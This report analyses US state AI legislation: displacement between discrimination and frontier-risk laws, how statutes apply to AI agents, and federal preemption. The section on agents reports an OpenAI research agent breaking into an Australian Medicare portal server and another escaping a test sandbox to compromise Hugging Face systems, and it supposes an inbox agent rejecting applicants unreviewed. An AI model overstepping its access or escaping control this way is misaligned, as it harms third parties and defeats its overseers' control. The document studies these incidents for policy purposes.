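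Discrimination and catastrophe are both reasons to regulate AI, and a hearing on one can easily turn to the other, so they may be more like the war and the recession than the war and the deficit. Zhu also cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either had no effect on coverage of another or increased it. But *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, by Jang and Park, found that some topics displaced others in South Korean news and social media after a ferry disaster in 2014.

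These studies measured news coverage and public concern, not legislation. Zhu expected issues to compete more strongly in government, because a state can't spend the same money on two problems. That budget limit matters less here, since a law that makes companies publish documents costs the state little.

### Experiments on the reverse worry

Most public debate has been about the opposite claim, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from present harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

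One group read five headlines with short summaries about existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how large its impact would be.

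The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
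| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the 0.42-point drop in the second study looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study.

These experiments bear only partly on state legislatures. They tested whether catastrophe distracts from immediate harms, but immediate harms could still distract from catastrophe. One issue can gain from coverage of another without the second gaining from coverage of the first, as the recession did in Zhu's study. One group in the experiments read about immediate harms, but the article's regressions cover only the effects of the existential headlines.

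Survey participants can also rate both risks highly, while a committee chair with time for only one more hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown. Like the study, this paper addresses the reverse worry, that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to immediate harms.

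Hoes and Gilardi also found that, whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. A legislator whose voters share these views has a good reason to legislate on discrimination first, even if the two issues don't compete for attention.

### How many bills addressed each risk

In 2025 state legislators introduced more bills on important decisions about people than on the most powerful models. The supplement to the report by Gluck and colleagues gives these shares:

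| Category | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| High-risk and automated decisions | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| AI safety, such as testing and whistleblower protection | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

A bill could apparently belong to more than one category, so multiplying these shares by 210 would not give the number of bills. The shares can still be compared with each other. High-risk decisions came up about four times as often as frontier models, and 1.4 times as often as frontier models and AI safety combined.

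Frontier bills were less common that year than bills on high-risk decisions, but if the two were competing for votes, the frontier bills did better. California and New York both passed frontier bills, while no state enacted a broad new law on high-risk decisions. Nineteen of the bills on high-risk decisions never got past introduction.

Pham and colleagues also sorted their 1,804 bills by topic, based on the words in them, into seven clusters, none of which was about catastrophe. The largest were synthetic content and generative AI, with 542 bills, and task forces, with 531. Consumer protection and system regulation, which includes most bills like Colorado's, had 319.

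This suggests that bills on catastrophe were rare, but not that there were none. A few bills that use words like "developer", "risk" and "audit" would probably end up in the consumer protection cluster. Pham and colleagues give one such bill, Vermont's H 341 on "inherently dangerous" AI systems, as an example of that cluster. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note that the bill combines rules usually found in separate bills on foundation models and automated decisions.

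The yearly figures are a better test of displacement. If Colorado's law had led legislators elsewhere to focus on discrimination, consumer protection bills should have made up a larger share after May 2024.

| Share of bills | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 16.3% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 17.8% | 32.9% | 21.6% |

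The share in early 2025 was almost the same as in 2023, before Colorado acted. Synthetic content, mainly deepfakes, was the topic that surged in 2024, a presidential election year.

Interest in frontier models also grew after Colorado passed its law. Gluck and colleagues name five states with frontier bills in 2025. By early 2026, when California and New York already had frontier laws, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills in six more states: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. They also counted twelve bills in eight states that would let people appeal automated decisions. These counts give no evidence that the discrimination bills slowed the growth of interest in frontier models, though it might have been faster without them.

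### Whether the same people worked on both

In the first two states to pass frontier laws, different legislators led on discrimination and catastrophic risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sponsored California's main discrimination bills, while Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored a bill on high-risk systems, and Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act.

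The California senator Jerry McNerney worked on both kinds of problem. He sponsored SB 7, a 2025 bill on automated decisions at work, and SB 813, the 2026 law on independent verification of AI systems, and the legislature passed both. Bauer-Kahan, the California senator Steve Padilla and James Maroney in Connecticut, who also sponsored discrimination bills, branched out into chatbots.

New York, California and Massachusetts introduced the most bills in Pham and colleagues' consumer protection cluster. New York and California also passed frontier laws, and Massachusetts has considered a close copy of California's. This may only reflect how active their legislatures are, since these three states introduce the most AI bills in general. Bills can compete for hearings and floor time even when they have different sponsors, but if discrimination bills simply crowded out bills on catastrophic risk,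 we would expect the states with the most consumer protection bills to have done less on frontier AI.

### Which states have both kinds of law

The conclusion of the argument is about laws, so one can test it by sorting the fifty states. The coding rule here is as follows:

- A state has an **early discrimination law** if, by the end of 2024, it had enacted a statute aimed at discrimination by private companies that use AI or algorithms in decisions such as hiring or lending.
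- A state has a **frontier law** if, by October 2026, it had enacted duties for developers of frontier models because of catastrophic risk.
- City laws, agency rules and vetoed bills do not count. A law that the state later repealed does, because legislators still spent time on it.

| | Frontier law | No frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| **Early discrimination law** | Illinois | Colorado |
| **No early discrimination law** | California, New York | The other 46 states |

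Colorado fits the displacement claim, but Illinois contradicts it. Illinois passed HB 3773 in 2024. The law amends the state's Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Less than five months after it took effect, the legislature passed SB 315, the frontier law with yearly audits. Illinois had also restricted the use of race in hiring and credit algorithms a few years earlier, so its interest in discrimination was not new.

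HB 3773 was a narrow amendment and may have taken far less time than Colorado's law, so Illinois may not be evidence against displacement. But if only broad discrimination laws displace other issues, Colorado is the only case, and a single case can't establish a pattern. A stronger defense of displacement is that Illinois could copy most of its frontier law from California and New York. If borrowed text makes a law easy to write, a busy legislature can still pass it, and displacement would delay frontier laws instead of preventing them.

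Forty-six states passed neither a frontier law nor an early discrimination law, so a discrimination law of their own cannot explain why they did not act on catastrophic risk.

The table would also change under different coding rules. Counting New York City's 2021 law on hiring software would give New York both kinds of law. Moving the cutoff to the end of 2025 would add Texas, which banned intentional discrimination through AI that year and has no frontier law.

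### Why three adopters cannot settle the question

Suppose that discrimination laws have no effect, and that three of the fifty states pass frontier laws at random. The chance that neither Colorado nor Illinois is among them is

$$\frac{48}{50} \times \frac{47}{49} \times \frac{46}{48} \approx 0.88$$

If Illinois had not acted, no state would have both kinds of law. Chance alone would produce that result 88% of the time, even though the table would look like perfect displacement.

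Some states were more likely to act than others. Leaving out the four states with no regular session in 2026 only lowers the figure to 87%. If just ten states, including Colorado and Illinois, had any real prospect of passing a frontier law, the figure would still be 47%.

The actual result, in which one of the two states passed a frontier law, isn't very informative either. Suppose each had a 30% chance of doing so if discrimination laws make no difference, and a 15% chance if they cut the odds of success in half. The probability that exactly one passes a frontier law is then

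$$2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 = 42\%$$

with no displacement, and

$$2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = 25.5\%$$

with displacement. The result is about 1.6 times as likely if there is no displacement. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 62% confident that there is none. Illinois refutes only the strict claim that a state with a discrimination law will not go on to regulate catastrophic risk.

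### Colorado as the best case for displacement

If displacement happened anywhere, it was probably in Colorado. Legislators there returned to the discrimination law in three sessions. The law's sponsor was the Senate majority leader, so the dispute took up the time of someone with unusual influence over what the Senate did.

But legislators still had time for another AI issue. In the 2026 session in which Colorado replaced its discrimination law, it also enacted HB 1263, a law on chatbots. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists the law as having rules on disclosure, minors and the detection of harm.

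A long fight can also discourage legislators without using up their time. After two years of complaints from businesses, some may have been reluctant to impose new duties on AI developers. Governor Polis, who had supported a ban on state AI regulation, was another obstacle. Either could explain why Colorado has no frontier law. Evidence for displacement itself would be a frontier bill that Colorado's leaders set aside, saying they did so because the discrimination law was taking too long.

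### Developers, market size and vetoes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which helps explain why it passed the first frontier law. Its legislators could hear from the companies, their employees and their critics within the state. But Illinois also adopted a frontier law, and none of the three companies is based there. Market size better explains why California, New York and Illinois all adopted these laws, because a frontier developer can't easily give up a market as large as any of them. Colorado's legislators had less leverage over these companies, but they had many employers, lenders and landlords in the state to regulate.

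Vetoes make the order of events look more meaningful than it was. If Governor Newsom had not vetoed SB 1047, California would have had a strict law on catastrophic risk four months after Colorado passed its discrimination law. California's own discrimination bill, AB 2930, failed to become law that same year.

New York could even be evidence that attention to catastrophe displaced attention to discrimination. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the final version of the RAISE Act as enacted and the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act as failed. The failed bill resembled Colorado's law, with risk management and impact assessments to prevent algorithmic discrimination. But it would also have covered far more businesses than the RAISE Act, which may be enough to explain why it failed.

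### The rise of chatbot laws

The evidence that chatbots took over state legislatures' AI agenda is stronger than the evidence that discrimination did. According to Gluck and colleagues, states enacted no chatbot laws in 2024 and five in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. By that summer, Gluck and Fryc listed sixteen enacted chatbot laws in fifteen states, including eleven laws from 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen" in state capitols.

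Many of the bills respond to lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. A Florida mother, for example, sued Character.AI after her teenage son took his own life, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. The Future of Privacy Forum counted thirteen lawsuits by early 2026, most of them filed by parents, and found that the bills closely follow the complaints. Most bills would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and many would require a response when a user mentions suicide.

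Chatbot bills also have broader political support. Democrats introduced 53% of them and Republicans 46%, whereas Democrats introduced about 75% of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all passed chatbot laws without having passed an early discrimination law or a frontier law. If something displaced attention to catastrophic risk in those states, it was more likely concern for children's safety than Colorado's example.

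According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, frontier bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also required developers to take steps to protect children, such as publishing a child protection plan. So besides competing for attention, child safety could bring rules on catastrophic risk before legislators who would not otherwise have considered them, though none of these bills had become law by October. In Illinois, the frontier law passed while SB 3262, a bill on companion chatbots, failed.

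### Whether one AI law makes the next easier

Passing a law on AI discrimination could instead make a later law on catastrophic risk easier to write, because legislators and their staff learn how to define an AI system, which experts to call and what companies will object to.

Several states fit this pattern. Illinois passed its employment law in 2024, a law on AI in therapy in 2025 and its frontier law in 2026. California passed its frontier law in 2025, and its legislature later passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson, who report the bill's passage in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), know of no other state with such a ban. In Connecticut, Maroney's discrimination bills failed in 2024 and 2025, but his 2026 act passed with rules on chatbots. This fits Parinandi and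 colleagues' tentative finding that earlier AI bills in a state make an AI law more likely.

Illinois, California and Connecticut would probably pass many AI laws anyway. All three are wealthy and mostly vote for Democrats, and Illinois and California have full-time legislatures. A state with these traits could pass three AI laws in three years without learning anything from the first two.

Expertise may not carry over from one risk to another, either. Someone who has written rules for hiring software knows about notices, appeals and disparate impact, but not necessarily about computing thresholds or how to test whether a model could help build a weapon. The drafters of SB 315 could turn to California's and New York's laws for help with those subjects, and to advocates who had worked on California's.

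## What the existing laws cover when an AI agent causes harm

Discrimination bills could also have drawn legislators' attention away from AI agents, which carry out a task by taking many actions on their own. Neither Colorado's 2026 law nor California's frontier law defines an agent, but both can apply to one.

### Why agents fit the statutes badly

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that systems built for one task mostly serve as tools for making decisions, whether in hiring, lending or housing. A credit-scoring program, for example, helps a bank decide whether to approve a loan. Wang and colleagues argue that these systems therefore raise similar concerns, and that legislators can write one set of rules on notice, explanation and discrimination for all of them. Colorado's 2024 law is one of their examples.

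General-purpose models have no shared role of this kind, and agents built on them are even harder to describe as decision tools. An agent asked to arrange a trip might read a hundred emails, log in to three websites, spend money and cancel a meeting. It may be impossible to pick out one of these steps as the decision.

It can also be hard to say which company is responsible. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, and a customer gives the product passwords and instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that people are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen, which is why phone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Similarly, under product liability law, companies that supply parts are generally liable only if the part was defective or they were substantially involved in building it into the product. But courts applying this rule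 assume they can tell the part from the product, and a company that fine-tunes a model changes the part itself.

Finally, an agent can harm a stranger. A bank knows which borrowers it has rejected, but the owner of a website that an agent breaks into may never have heard of the agent's user or developer.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose that in 2027 a recruiter at a Colorado company gives an agent access to a work inbox and asks it to handle the mail. In one week the agent answers questions, books interviews, archives some applications unopened and sends thirty rejections that the recruiter never reads. The company has to answer five questions to find out whether Colorado's SB 26-189 applies.

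1. Does the agent process personal data and generate output that someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual? It reads applications and turns people down, so almost certainly yes.
2. Is it exempt as an office tool? The law exempts a tool that a person uses "solely" to summarize, organize, draft or route information for human review. An agent that only drafted rejections for the recruiter to approve might qualify, but this one sends them.
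3. Is it exempt as a chatbot? The law exempts technology that talks to consumers to inform them or answer questions, if nobody configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits them.
4. Was there a consequential decision? The definition includes any "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to selection for a job. Because of the word "action", the company can't escape by arguing that the agent never really decided anything.
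5. Did the agent's output materially influence the outcome? It produced the outcome, so yes.

The law probably covers even archiving an application unopened, because it excludes "administrative routing" and "workflow management" only when they do not materially influence who is selected.

The chatbot exemption is the company's best argument. If the recruiter told the agent to turn down weak applicants, someone intended to use it for hiring and the exemption does not apply. If the recruiter only wanted a tidy inbox, the company can truthfully say that nobody intended the agent to make hiring decisions. The attorney general could reply that the agent's purpose was to manage mail, which the exemption does not cover. A test based on intent works reasonably well for a chatbot that only answers questions, but less well for a system that can do things nobody intended.

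If the law does apply, nearly all the duties fall on the employer. The company that sold the inbox agent must provide documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or licensed the agent for. The company that trained the model is not a "developer" if someone else built the model into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. So the employer has 30 days to tell thirty people what part the software played in their rejection, and will probably have no documentation on how the agent judges applicants. Anyone who reviews a rejection must also be able to understand the main factors behind it. For a scoring tool these might be a short list of inputs, but an agent's reasons may be spread over dozens of steps.

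An employer that doesn't know about the rejections can't do any of this. The law requires employers to keep records for three years, which in practice means logging what the agent does. Colorado's 2024 law would have had the same weakness, because a company would not have assessed an inbox assistant for discrimination unless it realized the assistant was rejecting applicants.

The frontier laws don't cover this harm, even if the agent runs on a frontier model, because thirty lost job opportunities are neither a catastrophe nor an incident that the developer has to report.

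### An agent that breaks into a government portal

The second case is real. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

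The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

If the portal had belonged to Colorado and SB 26-189 had been in force, the law would not have applied, even though health care and essential government services are on its list of fields. As far as anyone knows, the agent had not processed personal data, and its actions did not concern a particular person. Copying a million patient records might have met the personal-data requirement, but the agent would still not have made a decision about any patient. The law also does not treat a company as a developer if it builds and uses a system only for research that involves no consequential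 decisions.

California's SB 53 comes closer because it was already in force, OpenAI is based in California, and the law covers a company's internal use of its own models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires a large developer's safety framework to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, but the breach fell far short of the death or damage the definition requires.

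A developer must also report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Assuming the agent ran on a frontier model, the breach does not seem to have been any of them.

| Incident that a developer must report | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No, the agent broke into another organization's server |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
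| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Control was arguably lost, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Published accounts describe no deception of OpenAI |

The third kind has a much lower threshold than the definition of catastrophic risk. If an agent got out of control in a hospital's computers and one patient died, the developer would have to report it. But the statute does not define "loss of control". If a company gives an agent internet access and the agent uses it to hack a portal, a lawyer could argue either that the company lost control or that it never set limits.

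The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The law firm Sparke Helmore describes another OpenAI incident, in which an agent broke out of a sealed testing environment, got onto the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can break out without deceiving anyone, so whether California's clause applies would depend on whether this one deceived OpenAI in the process and whether the test was designed to elicit deception.

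Illinois's law covers the same kinds of incident, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so its shorter deadline would not have helped. Neither Illinois's law nor New York's was in effect in June.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. The company told Australia 29 days later by emailing an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff did not see the email until the next day.

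If the breach had been a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline or Illinois's 72-hour deadline would have shortened the 29 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. In the Hugging Face case, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed only after the victim had contained the attack and the FBI had been alerted. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and so report fewer.

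The breach put nobody in imminent danger, so the report would also have gone only to California's emergency office, not to the portal's owner. Members of the public can file reports too, so the owner could have reported the breach to California, but only if the owner had known about the breach and who was behind it.

OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 indirectly if it had promised in its framework to monitor internal agents for this kind of behavior and had not done so.

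### Negligence, consumer law and computer crime

Much older laws apply to both cases. California's general negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025). The rule is not limited to listed fields or to models above a computing threshold. SB 26-189 preserves existing rights under consumer protection, discrimination and product liability law.

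If the recruiter's agent turned down mostly older applicants, those applicants could sue for age discrimination. Under SB 26-189, using such technology does not excuse a violation of other laws, so the employer could not defend itself by blaming the software. The seller would share responsibility only if it had offered the agent for this use. Employers can generally reject people for bad reasons as long as those reasons are lawful, so an applicant rejected for such a reason may have no claim.

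Consumer law would help a customer whom a company had misled. If the seller had promised that its inbox agent would never send a message without approval, the employer might have a claim for deception. Australia had not bought anything from OpenAI, so consumer law would be little use to the portal's owner.

The owner would do better with a negligence claim, but would have to show a loss that the court is willing to compensate. The loss was mainly the cost of investigating and fixing the server, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. OpenAI could also argue that the portal was badly secured.

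Computer crime laws, which seem the most natural fit for a hack, usually depend on what a person intended or knew. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorization. The OpenAI researchers had apparently asked only for research on medical spending, and an agent cannot be prosecuted. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

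### California's rule on autonomous AI

California Governor Newsom signed AB 316 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

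The law covers every company in the chain, including the model's developer, the seller of the inbox agent and the employer. It sets no minimum for computing power or damage. Its definition of AI, quoted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments.

But AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and it leaves most other defenses available. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and who else was at fault. The seller of the inbox agent couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody would expect an email assistant to reject job applicants and that the recruiter should not have given it so much freedom, and a jury might find those arguments just as persuasive.

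Developers' argument that they could not have foreseen the harm should get weaker as incidents accumulate. In early 2026 a developer might have said that it did not expect a research agent to hack a government server. After the Medicare breach, a developer that gave a similar agent internet access without monitoring it would have a hard time making that claim. This may make negligence law more useful in cases where agents cause harm, without any new statute.

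AB 316 is worded broadly enough to cover AI agents, though it does not seem to have been written with them in mind. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill's author pointed to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

### What legislatures have done about agents

The Future of Privacy Forum's review of the 2025 state legislative sessions listed agentic AI among the topics that were only starting to emerge. That still seems about right, since Colorado's 2026 law, the frontier laws and AB 316 can all apply to AI agents, but none sets general rules for them.

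Connecticut's 2026 act, SB 5, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, using California's thresholds for computing and revenue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An employee who saw an internal agent evading its controls might be able to report it safely if the danger was serious enough. Such protection is useful because outsiders often can't see how a company uses its own models.

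Australia has gone further in its proposals. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Its advisers also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct, so prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended a hack. According to ABC News, companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended. Neither account mentions a minimum number of deaths. However, the government has not published a bill. A duty to report every case of misaligned behavior could also produce too many reports to read.

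### Inherited definitions or a new technology

The gap may exist because legislators inherited definitions that were designed for scoring tools and do not suit agents, or because agents are too new for legislators to have dealt with them.

The first explanation works best for the inbox agent. Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, when companies were already selling agents, but kept a framework built around decisions about individuals. Its exemptions are based on the assumptions that a person reviews what an office tool produces and that a chatbot only gives information. These assumptions are reasonable for older software but fail when the software acts for itself. Still, the drafters did add the word "action" to the definition, which suggests they could adapt it, whether or not they were thinking of agents.

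The first explanation, inherited definitions, does not fit the Medicare breach well. SB 53 has a different origin from Colorado's law and does not use the term "consequential decision", but it doesn't require a report of the breach either. Ignorance doesn't explain this gap, because the law's findings mention malfunctions, hacking and loss of control. Its drafters knew that models might act on their own and chose to cover only the most serious results. This third explanation, deliberate narrowing, fits the history of a bill that followed a veto. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when the breach happened, so inherited definitions can't explain why it was unprepared.

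Wang and colleagues recommend that laws usually target how people use AI and the results, and use technical measures such as computing thresholds only as a last resort. Colorado's law targets specific uses, so it doesn't cover an agent that does something outside them. A rule about results could, for instance, require a company whose AI system gets into someone else's computer without permission to tell the owner within a few days of finding out. This would be simpler because it needs no list of fields or computing threshold, but it would still depend on the company noticing the breach.

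The next bills that states introduce should help show which explanation is right. If inherited definitions are the main obstacle, states that already have "consequential decision" in their laws should respond to agents mostly by amending that definition, and should continue to overlook harm to strangers. States without the phrase should be more likely to write rules on hacking or damage. If newness is the main reason, both groups should introduce similar bills at about the same time, after well-known incidents. Records of committees rejecting broader wording to win votes would be evidence that legislators narrowed the laws deliberately.

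Little of this evidence exists yet. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and Australia announced the Medicare breach in September. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then, so most legislators will have their first chance to respond to either incident in the 2027 sessions.

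## How federal preemption could fix or erase the states' choices

Congress may legislate on AI agents, and on the other subjects the state laws cover, before most states do. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a single statute could displace the laws of Colorado, California and other states. That would be diffusion by coercion, in which a higher government makes the choice for the states. Policy can also spread upward, when Congress copies a state. The leading federal bill of 2026 would do both, because it takes much of its text from California's frontier AI law and would stop California from enforcing that law.

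### How a preemption clause sorts state laws

A preemption clause specifies which state laws a federal statute displaces, and a savings clause specifies which ones it leaves in force. To tell whether a state law survives, a lawyer checks whether the preemption clause covers it and, if so, whether the savings clause exempts it.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest pair of clauses so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Section 9 of the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and the reporting of safety incidents. It leaves states free to pass or enforce:

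- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how people and companies use AI, including civil rights and consumer protection law, if they put no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI; and
- rules on the state government's own purchase and use of AI.

Illinois's yearly audit falls under the first clause, and the second clause does not exempt it. Colorado's 2026 law falls outside the first clause, because telling applicants why software turned them down is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so the second clause is irrelevant to it.

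The wording also limits what states could do about AI agents. The clause on incidents covers a developer's reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and it sets no minimum for deaths or damage. So a state could not make a developer tell a state agency that the developer's agent had broken into a server, though it could probably still make the developer warn the server's owner if that was a private business.

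California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not "new" under the clause because they have existed since January 2026, so the state can keep enforcing them. A court would start from the text, even though the sponsors clearly don't intend this reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is aimed at.

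### The 2025 moratorium

The first serious proposal, the moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, was much blunter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly restricted states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt. They could not have enforced discrimination laws like Colorado's, which regulated automated decisions, or chatbot laws, since a chatbot is an AI system. No state had a frontier law yet, but the moratorium would have made it pointless for Governor Newsom to sign SB 53 later.

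Negotiators cut the ban from ten years to five, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress had passed no preemption law when President Trump signed an executive order three weeks later.

### The December 2025 order and its Task Force

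The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states, though, like any executive order, it cannot repeal state laws.

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for interfering with interstate commerce.
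- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and make states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband program.
- Other agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such law or agree not to enforce it.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
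- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when a state law that makes models alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

The conditions on grants are coercion of the same kind as the threat to highway money that raised the drinking age.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's. It suggests that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, but the law did not require this. Colorado's framing became a target for the president because the state acted first. The order does not mention catastrophic risk, but its instructions on disclosure could be used against the frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure.

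The order exempts state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure, and on the government's own use of AI, and allows other topics to be added. But these exemptions limit only what Trump's advisers may ask Congress to preempt, so the Task Force could still sue over a chatbot law.

The federal government has joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but the court has not yet ruled. The administration may have had more effect in Utah, without a lawsuit. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, died in the Utah Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Many bills die in committee without any such letter, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the letter stopped this one. Fiefia has since ousted a sitting state senator and can try again from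 the Senate.

### The White House proposal of March 2026

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House released on March 20, 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the proposal creates no legal duties. It asks Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development (Alston & Bird) and those that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint*).

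Federal preemption would override the frontier laws because they regulate development. Its effect on discrimination laws is harder to predict, because "undue" could cover every duty in Colorado's 2026 law or none of them. Child safety laws would be restricted least. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a recommendation for federal privacy and age-verification rules on AI services that children are likely to use. An online summary, *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026*, lists child safety among the few areas left to the states, along with fraud prevention, zoning and procurement.

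Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had published a draft bill two days earlier. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) calls the bill the clearest example of how the proposal could become a statute. Alston & Bird note, however, that the bill differs from the White House's position on copyright and developers' liability.

### The two Obernolte–Trahan bills

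Before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that ran to 269 pages according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It would have left in place general laws and rules on what happens after a model's release.

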